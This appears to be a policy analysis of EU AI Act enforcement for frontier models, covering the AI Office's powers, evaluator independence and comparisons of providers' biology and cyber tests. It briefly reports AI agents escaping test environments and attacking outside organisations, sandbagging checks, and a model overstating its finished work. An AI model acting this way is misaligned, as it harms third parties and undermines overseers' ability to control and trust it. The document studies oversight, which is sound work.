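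The second draft of the Code required providers to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, along with early versions of the four risks that are now mandatory. The final Code includes discrimination only as one of many examples that providers draw on when they look for further risks.

Industry had pressed for more flexibility. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, still found parts of that draft "overly complex, inflexible" and beyond what the Act required. The Commission had also turned towards competitiveness and cutting red tape since the EU adopted the Act, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). None of this proves that lobbying caused a particular change, and the drafters gave technical reasons for their changes.

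### Who has signed, and what the others must do

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies for which the safety chapter may never matter. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese providers, are not on the list. Meta declined to sign because it was concerned that the Code could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

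A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show by "alternative adequate means" that it does. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that do not comply. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that a non-signatory carry out a gap analysis, which compares its own measures with those in the Code.

Non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. This gives providers a practical reason to sign, although a non-signatory could in principle run the same tests.

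A harmonised standard could eventually replace the Code and might specify the common protocols that Article 55 mentions. The third draft describes the Code as a possible bridge to such a standard. The standard may take a long time to arrive, since the EU's July 2026 amendments cite delays in preparing standards for another part of the Act, the rules on high-risk AI systems.

Until then, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Signatories choose whether to sign an updated version and may withdraw at any time, so any new requirement for common tests would depend on their consent.

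## What can the EU's AI Office and outside evaluators change?

The Code of Practice lets a provider choose its tests but requires it to send the results to the AI Office. If the Office doubted those results before August 2026, it could only engage with the provider informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to compel providers to answer questions and open their models to inspection. External evaluators are the other check on a provider's choices, because the Code normally requires them to test the model too.

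### The Office's powers

The AI Act gives these powers to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the four main articles. The last column of the table adds examples of how each power could affect a disputed evaluation.

| Article | What the Commission can do | Possible use in a dispute over a test |
|---|---|---|
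| 91 | Demand documents and information | Ask for the logs of every run, including any the provider left out of its Model Report |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so | Run a different test, or repeat the provider's test with a larger token budget |
| 93 | Order the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Act on a worrying result |
| 101 | Fine the provider | Penalise a breach of the rules, a misleading answer or a refusal to give access |

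Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to any provider with a turnover above €500 million.

Article 92 matters most for the choice of test (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 92*). The Office may evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks in the EU, especially after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise it. It doesn't need an alert or a suspected breach for this. It must consult the AI Board, and it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

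An Article 92 evaluation can have legal consequences that a provider's own test does not. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can order the provider to reduce that risk under Article 93. However, the Act does not require providers to pass such an evaluation before releasing a model.

The Office also prefers to start with persuasion. On its help desk for the Act, the European Commission says its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and that it may use its formal powers if these are not enough.

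### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU, so he has seen the process from their side.

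The Commission asked providers how they protect their models from theft, how they monitor them after release, how much access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office could use the answers to judge whether an external evaluation was a serious test or a brief look at a restricted version of the model.

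Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Many of the questions were about copyright. Virkkunen said in August that not every provider had received one, because the Commission was already in close contact with some. By October she had confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

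By then both American companies had admitted to accidents during testing. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

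*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December, based on unnamed sources, that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So the Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of either company's models, four months after it gained the power to conduct one.

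The case against the two companies could fail because the Act may not cover the incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts have also questioned how far the Commission's powers extend. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the sceptics are right, the Office could examine how a provider tested a model it later released, but might have little power over tests of a model that never leaves the company.

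### Who would do the inspecting

The EU already tests some models with the companies' cooperation. By 10 September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. Before August, the EU had to negotiate for such access, as AISI still does. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that at one stage in those talks, the Commission had not yet decided which EU bodies would get access to OpenAI's model, and Anthropic was proving harder to deal with than OpenAI.

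The AI Office has a small staff for the number of companies it supervises. In a parliamentary reply, Virkkunen put the AI safety unit at over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In August the Office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, partly to support model testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

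Some civil-society groups think the Office has too little capacity to check providers' results. Uuk summarises an open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results and computing-power figures.

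### How far an inspection can go

An evaluator with only an ordinary customer's access can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or a safeguard is hiding it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, therefore gives the AI Office a claim to much deeper access when it evaluates a model under Article 92.

The Commission must specify in a formal decision what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It can also include every level of access that the provider's employees have, and more.

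Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraints materially impede the evaluation, so a provider could hardly justify offering only a version that refuses every cyber task. The Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which matter for agent tasks because a slow connection could prevent evaluators from using a large token budget in the time they have.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, a provider could read the Office's tasks in its logs and train its next model to fail them. The regulation does not specify how the Commission would verify that logging was off. Running the model on the Commission's own computers would solve this problem, but the regulation mentions access to the weights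 without stating whether the Commission may copy them.

### Rules for the Commission's experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, from the Scientific Panel or through public procurement. When it assesses their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

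The Commission weighs an expert's recent contracts with model providers, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. A ban on recent contracts would leave the Commission with fewer experts to choose from, because many of the organisations with experience of testing frontier models gained it by working for the companies that make them. Each expert must declare any interests and protect the provider's secrets. The provider may object to an appointment in writing, but it does not choose the expert.

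### Stopping a release

Under the same regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. This is the closest the EU rules come to blocking a release. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must have found an apparent breach of the Act. A high score on a dangerous-capability evaluation would therefore not be enough. The Commission would also have to argue that the provider had breached the Act, for example by failing to assess or reduce the risk that the score revealed.

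Another difficulty is that the Office may not receive the full Model Report until the day of release or later. Unless it learned of a problem earlier, through dialogue with the provider or from a whistleblower, it would usually be acting on a model that people were already using.

The Commission can fine a provider up to five years after the conduct in question ends. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. Researchers may find better ways to draw out a model's abilities in that time, and their results could show that a provider's original test missed something. Whether the provider broke the rules would still depend on what it should have done at the time.

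### The tests that the Office is having built

The AI Office is paying contractors to build the tools it needs to test models. The tender is worth €9.08 million and has six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one type of risk: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks. The sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for testing agents, which is roughly what AISI uses Inspect for.

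The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists similar tasks for the five risk lots, with some variation. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They then develop new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission" and fit existing public evaluations into the same framework. They also write a reference procedure and a reporting template, and carry out red-teaming and uplift studies when the Office asks for them. They give regular briefings on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques.

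A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, won the CBRN contract. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists three subcontractors: the research organisation GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN weapons expertise, and Equistamp for engineering. The work runs for three years and includes assessments of frontier models. FAR.AI is also a red-teaming subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

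For the consortium's biology evaluations, SecureBio (2026) plans to adapt tests it already has, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and to write new ones for threat scenarios they do not cover. It will also measure how human experts perform, to give the Office a baseline for models' scores. SecureBio had earlier won a contract from CAISI for biological evaluations, so EU and US biology tests may resemble each other even though the International Network has not agreed on any common tasks.

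The budget limits what the contractors can do. If the Commission divided it equally, each lot would get about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year over three years. That could pay for question sets and agent tasks, but probably not for many uplift studies.

### Would this be a common suite?

On paper, contractors commissioned by the Office would supply most of a specification: the risk, scenarios, tasks, human baseline and thresholds. The reference procedure could also specify elicitation and scoring. The thresholds are the most unusual part, since none of the Network's documents sets one.

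Providers have no duty to take the tests. The Office decides case by case whether to evaluate a model under Article 92. It could run the same tests on every model with systemic risk, which would make the results easier to compare than those in providers' own Model Reports. But with a safety unit of about 40 people, it might not manage this for every new version, and a provider could still release its model before the tests began.

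Keeping the tools private should make them useful for longer, but it means outside researchers can't check them for mistakes and providers can't run the tests themselves before release.

The Office could still influence providers' own tests by publishing its scenarios, thresholds or reference procedure. Signatories of the Code have promised evaluations that are at least state of the art, so a provider that used a much weaker procedure than the published one would have to explain why. A provider whose threshold was far higher than the Office's could expect to be asked whether that threshold was "appropriate".

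### Three legal routes to prescribed tests

The EU could also write tests into its rules. The Act offers three main ways to do this, but none would require a provider to use a particular test.

| Route | Who writes the rules | Must a provider follow them? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No, but following them creates a presumption of compliance | No standard has replaced the Code |
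| Common specifications (Article 41) | The Commission | No, but a provider that departs from them must show that its own method is at least equivalent | The Commission does not appear to have adopted any for general-purpose models |
| Revised Code of Practice | Drafters working with the AI Office, after consultation | No, signatories can decline to sign the new version | The Office must review the Code at least every two years, so by summer 2027 |

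A harmonised standard would best fit the wording of Article 55, which already refers to standardised protocols. The Commission's first request for standards under the Act concerned high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, and that work has run late. Standards bodies also work by consensus among experts, many of them from industry, so providers would help to write the tests.

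Common specifications would give the Commission the most control, but Article 41 allows them only as a fallback. The Commission must first ask the standards bodies for a harmonised standard. It may write specifications only if those bodies refuse, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, and if no suitable one is likely within a reasonable time. Even then, a provider could keep its own test if it justified the test as equivalent. Evaluators A and B would probably disagree about what counts as equivalent, but whoever departed from the official method would now have to prove equivalence.

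A revised Code could name tests sooner, since it needs no request to a standards body. But a company that disliked the new tests could withdraw or refuse to sign, and would then have to show compliance in some other way, as Meta does now. A revision could keep its tests current by referring to a list that the Office updates, but signatories would then be agreeing in advance to tests they had not seen.

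### When the provider hires the tester

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires providers to have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. A provider is exempt if the model qualifies for the lighter path for "similarly safe or safer" models, or if the provider searched early, for example with a public call, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

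The Code doesn't settle who designs the external test, so the provider and the evaluator negotiate this in their contract, along with the time available, the model version and the right to publish. An evaluation could be reported as external whether the evaluator brought its own tasks and chose its own token budget or ran a test that the provider designed. Running the provider's test would show whether the provider had carried it out correctly, but not whether it was the right test.

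A provider can also influence the result by choosing whom to hire. Suppose that three evaluators are equally qualified and independent, and that their tests detect 95%, 85% and 60% of dangerous models. A provider that knows this and wants approval hires the third. If every provider did the same with the 1,000 models in the earlier example, 120 dangerous models would pass, the same number as under the regulator's outdated test, even though no evaluator was dishonest and no provider interfered with a test. Real providers can't know detection rates this precisely, but they can read evaluators' past reports to see who tends to find problems.

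Letting providers hire evaluators still has practical advantages. The provider knows when a model will be ready, can give access quickly and pays for the evaluation, which saves work and money for a public office with a small staff. Evaluators also have a reputation to protect, because their approval is worth little if they approve everything. The strength of this incentive depends on whether outsiders find out when an evaluator has missed something.

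### Scoring the evaluators

On 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, reports on the discussion. Under the proposal, evaluators should know the field of the risk they test for, have the skills to run an evaluation, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

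Financial influence is hard to exclude while the provider pays the evaluator, but a score can express its degree. For example, an evaluator that earns 5% of its income from a provider can more easily afford to lose the contract than one that earns 80%. The participants raised some concerns and suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The Office describes the report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

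Scores could make it harder for a provider to hire a weak or dependent evaluator, and could help the Office decide which external results to check again. They would not fully solve the problem of the three evaluators, who were equally qualified and independent. The Office would also have to measure how often each evaluator's tests detect a known danger, perhaps by giving every evaluator the same model with a dangerous ability that the Office had already confirmed.

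### Evaluators inside the company

An external evaluator who arrives shortly before release sees a finished model and whatever the provider chooses to show. In an embedded evaluation, outsiders get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. They could see whether the provider had run a test six times and reported only one run, or had stopped a test while the model was still making progress. They could also examine unreleased models that the provider uses internally.

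The AI Office plans an online workshop on the idea in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, asks for proposals and gives examples of what they might cover, including Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, a GovAI white paper on embedded assessments, and a public letter on minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI. Apollo and the forum's members know what the work requires, but they could be candidates for it themselves, so they have an interest in generous terms.

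Much of the call concerns who controls the scope of an evaluation. The Office asks whether evaluators should see training data, records of internal use, monitoring systems and incident reports, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how evaluators could extend an assessment and who should resolve disputes over an extension. The inquiry into the OpenAI breach, by contrast, had to keep to its seven agreed questions.

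Publication is the other main issue. The Office asks on what grounds a provider should be able to redact or delay a report, and for how long. It mentions the possibility of marking each redaction and indicating whether the missing material affects the conclusions, so readers would know how far to trust a reassuring summary.

Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to see its choices as normal, or hope for a job there. The call therefore mentions rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator could not join the company. It also includes a question about which risks embedded evaluators are best placed to assess. They would probably help most with loss of control, because much of that danger arises from how a company uses its own models. Embedding is probably less useful for tests of biological knowledge, which an outsider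 can run through ordinary access to the model.

The Code does not require embedded evaluations, but the Office has described the workshop as a discussion of the state of the art. If experts and providers came to regard embedded evaluations as part of the state of the art, signatories could find it harder to justify not using them, even if the Code did not change.

Hungary has raised the idea of placing EU teams inside providers. If public officials staffed them, providers would no longer choose or pay their evaluators, and the EU could decide what to test. Under Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission can already do something similar for a single investigation, by demanding access equal to an employee's and appointing the experts who use it. A permanent team could also watch a provider design its tests while there was still time to change them. Such teams would need many more specialists than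 the AI Office now employs, and it would matter even more whether the Act covers models before they reach the market.

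## What do providers test when they choose for themselves?

Most public evidence about a new model's dangers still comes from the company that built it. Providers usually publish this evidence in a system card, a document that accompanies a release and describes the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing the model. Tests for biological weapons risk are useful for comparing system cards because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run them and outsiders have examined some of the results.

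### Four providers side by side

Anthropic describes its biology tests in detail in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model. OpenAI (2026) published its card for GPT-6 Astra in September, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is about a year older, so xAI's practice may have changed since.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports how gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, performed in the company's biology tests. SecureBio reports results from its own biology tests of an unreleased version of a different OpenAI model.

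| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research, cyberattacks | Biology, cybersecurity, self-improvement | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control |
| Biology tests | Expert red-teaming, a team exercise, five automated tests | Long written questions and tests of practical know-how (gpt-oss), SecureBio's virology test | Assessments against the company's capability levels, "static" tests, outside testing | Tests of "dual-use capabilities" |
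| Refusals and hidden ability | Mostly an earlier version without its safety training | Extra training (gpt-oss), a version that refused nothing (SecureBio) | A check for deliberate underperformance | "Abuse potential" measured separately from ability |
| Danger levels | CB-1 and CB-2 | High and Critical | Critical and tracked capability levels | Set out in a separate Risk Management Framework |

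The four risks in Google's 2026 report are the same four that the EU's Code makes mandatory. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered CBRN, cyber, manipulation and machine-learning research, with an "exploratory approach" to misaligned AI. The 2026 report groups machine-learning research and misalignment under loss of control, which suggests that the Code has influenced how Google organises its reporting.

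Companies treat manipulation differently. Google assesses models against a capability level for manipulation and devotes more pages to that assessment than to its cyber assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a test of how well a version with reduced safety training can plan and run a simulated influence campaign, but reports it under agentic safety, apart from the assessments of catastrophic risk. The two companies' tests have no common scale, so readers can't use them to compare how well the models manipulate people.

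### How Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

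The company ran five automated tests and set a result for each that it would consider notable.

| Test | Relevant to | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to acquire a virus (two tasks) | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 22.1%, the experts' average | 58% |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | CB-1 | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens | All criteria met for 1 of 10 |
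| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Above 75% of human participants, or above the best one | Above 75%, but not above the best on average |
| Predicting which altered viral shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Better |

The model reached a notable level on every test except the one on DNA screening. That test is strict, because Anthropic records even "low concern" only if a model meets the criteria for all ten pathogens, while an attacker would need just one. According to Anthropic, the automatic grader can also reject valid approaches and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus, so the company plans to drop the test. The reason is a good one, but the decision also shows that a provider can drop tests as well as choose them.

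The RNA test has an unusually strong human baseline. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for biologists who use machine learning. They were to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Each model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, and made eight attempts. One of Mythos 5.1's attempts at the prediction half of the task beat the best human, but Anthropic's notable level is based on the average attempt.

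That choice is defensible, because a user can't tell which of eight predictions is best without measuring the real molecules. But a team with a good laboratory could measure them, and the best attempt would be more relevant to that team than the average.

Anthropic also ran the RNA task with more resources, giving the models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The shorter run is the fair comparison with people, but it understates what the model can do with more time and material.

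The company has since found two other ways of scoring the RNA task that better distinguish between recent models. It reports both scores but hasn't set a threshold for a notable result on either.

### Why the experts' judgment outweighed the scores

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 might have reached CB-1 but had not reached CB-2. It based the second conclusion mainly on what people saw when they worked with the model.

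Specialists in biology and chemical defence used the model to develop attack scenarios, then rated how much it had helped on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while another gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for a world-leading expert. The chemists were so few and disagreed so widely that adding or removing one could change the overall result.

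In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to defend a crop against an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the experts' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise.

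This is some evidence that the model meets the CB-2 threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace scarce specialists. The evidence is limited because the task was defensive, and expertise in plant diseases is different from the expertise of the world's leading weapon designers. Every team also had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how much the model contributed, although seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it.

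However, Anthropic also lists weaknesses it considers disqualifying. The model rarely had new ideas and tended to propose the same design however the user phrased the request. It extended weak plans instead of challenging them. It reassured users about real obstacles until they pushed back, and some of its figures for doses and yields were guesses. People who knew the field caught these errors while others carried them into later work, so the model helped most where the user already had the expertise it was supposed to replace.

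This conclusion is less certain because the red team tested an earlier version trained only to be helpful, as the normal one tends to refuse such requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced in that version, so the released model could be more useful to an attacker than the experts' ratings suggest. The company says this modestly reduces its confidence, but it saw similar weaknesses in the released version. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic states that it ran every test on the final version, which contradicts its description of the method.

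The CB-2 threshold isn't numerical, so readers can't tell how much better a model would have to do to cross it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. He agrees that the model hasn't reached CB-2 but describes Anthropic's judgments in marginal cases as "ultimately a function of vibes".

Anthropic organised two further exercises for that model, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants had trouble with the software around the model, so a better interface might have raised the scores.

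### One virology test, three sets of scores

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, is the closest thing to a shared test in biology. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems in virology and include images. SecureBio tested an unreleased OpenAI model that scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. Among the models SecureBio had evaluated, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored all the experts.

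It is tempting to set Mythos 5.1's 58% beside this and conclude that Anthropic's model knows more virology. But Anthropic runs the test itself and recently updated its version to suit newer models. The update reversed the order of two older ones:

| Model | Anthropic's old version | Anthropic's updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |

Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful. If a change of software within one company can shift a model's score by four points, a six-point gap between two organisations' results shows little about the models. SecureBio's comparison of OpenAI's model with Google's is more trustworthy because the same evaluator tested both.

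Anthropic published both sets of scores, which at least lets a reader see how much the update changed them. Similarly, OpenAI updated some of Astra's alignment tests within three weeks of the release and added the model's results on the new versions to the card.

Easier biology tests are no longer informative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that models went from mostly below the expert baseline in early 2023 to near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice benchmarks. The Virology Capabilities Test was an exception, and scores of 52% and 58% still leave room to rank models. But models now outscore every expert tested, so the test no longer gives much reassurance that a lack of knowledge would stop an attacker.

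### Thresholds with similar names and different meanings

OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is close to Anthropic's CB-1. A model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's 2025 system card for a product that carries out tasks on a computer, reports that the company treated the model as High without definitive evidence that it could give such help. Anthropic makes the same kind of precautionary assumption about CB-1.

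At this level, test results no longer have much effect on what the two companies do, because both act as if the model were dangerous and apply safeguards. Anthropic says that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. This is sensible, and it also means that a provider gives up little by admitting that its model has crossed the threshold. The pressure to choose favourable tests, which the theory of persuasion predicts, should be stronger at the next threshold, where crossing would require new measures.

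Anthropic placed Mythos 5 and 5.1 below CB-2 but still restricted access to some advanced biology. It gave Opus 5.5 the same assessment and similar biological safeguards. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity level, and released the model with stronger protections.

Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra meets the threshold "with the right tools and access". AISI's results on its hardest cyber range support OpenAI's view that Astra is highly capable.

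Anthropic, by contrast, saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. The two companies may have reached different conclusions because their models differ, or because they used different tasks and definitions of "novel". One evaluator would have to test both models on the same targets to find out.

Providers also test different things because their products differ. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, so OpenAI needed to know what the model could do after retraining. That matters less for a model that customers can use only through the company's own service. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on a single model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A test of Fable shows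 what most users could get from the model, and a test of Mythos comes closer to showing what the model itself can do. Both are useful, but comparing one company's results for a product like Fable with another's for a product like Mythos would be a mistake.

The thresholds also change over time. Google published the first version of its safety framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has since added more thresholds. Two Google models that stayed below the company's thresholds in different years may not have been measured against the same ones.

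### What providers agree among themselves

Companies try to reduce some of these differences through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) draws on expert discussions among member firms. It describes an emerging consensus on the main cyber thresholds, how to test whether a model has crossed them, and how to manage the risk.

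Under that consensus, firms are to weigh the benefits a model brings to defenders, because many cyber skills are useful for both attack and defence. This leaves much to each firm's judgment. Two companies could agree that a model can break into well-protected networks and still disagree about whether to release it, because one expects defenders to gain more.

The forum's reports do not bind its members. Its earlier report on capability assessments also describes the field as a whole without detailing any one company's methods, so outsiders can't use it to check whether a particular provider follows the common practice.

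To make it easier for companies to start from the same text, METR published *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a public template for the framework that signatories of the Code must write. It describes each of the Code's four risks. Cyber offence, for example, includes lowering the barriers for attackers as well as making attacks more damaging. A company that used this wording would have reason to test whether its model helps beginners, even if it doesn't help experts.

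The template directs companies to use outside evidence as well as their own to identify risks. They would consider reports of serious incidents, data gathered after a model's release, and information from the AI Office, its Scientific Panel and the International Network of testing institutes. Companies would still have to turn that information into tasks, but they would find it harder to justify a set of tests that didn't cover a known incident.

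The November 2025 version of the *Safety and Security Framework* applies to models that a company develops or uses, as well as those it puts on the market. A company that adopted it would commit to assessing models it never releases, which the AI Act may not cover.

METR compared the policies of twelve companies as different as OpenAI, the chip maker NVIDIA and the Korean internet company Naver. The policies share components such as thresholds, protection of the model's weights and limits on deployment, but each company decides what these contain.

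### The case for letting providers choose

Providers know their models better than anyone else, so they sometimes notice things that a standard test would miss. For example, when Anthropic assesses whether AI can replace its own researchers, it no longer relies on its automated tests of AI research, because recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of them. It did not run these tests on Mythos 5.1, which would have looked like a substitute for a researcher if judged by them alone.

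Anthropic's staff used the model in their daily work before its release. They found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much it had finished and failed to check important claims. They concluded that it wasn't close to replacing them, especially senior staff. An outside evaluator with a fixed list of tasks and a few weeks could hardly have made the same observations.

But outsiders can't check them. Anthropic does not quote specific examples in the card, and it removed many of its measurements of research acceleration from the public version of its latest risk report. Those measurements matter because one sign the company looks for is a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate, published shortly before his November review, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He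 disputes the company's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold. Because the estimate is so close to a doubling, the way the company measures acceleration could determine whether it finds that the threshold has been crossed.

In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google similarly found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research from start to finish, although AI has begun to automate some parts of the process. Each company uses its own method to measure its own laboratory, so the results can't be compared to tell which is closer to automating its research.

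Red-teaming in biology is a second example of what a provider's broader testing can find. Mythos 5.1 performed at or above expert level on the automated tests. Only people working with it on long, open-ended problems discovered that it sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of published studies, though it almost never invented a reference. They also found that its laboratory plans ignored limits on space and staff. A common suite of only the automated tests would have missed both faults and made the model look more dangerous than Anthropic thinks it is.

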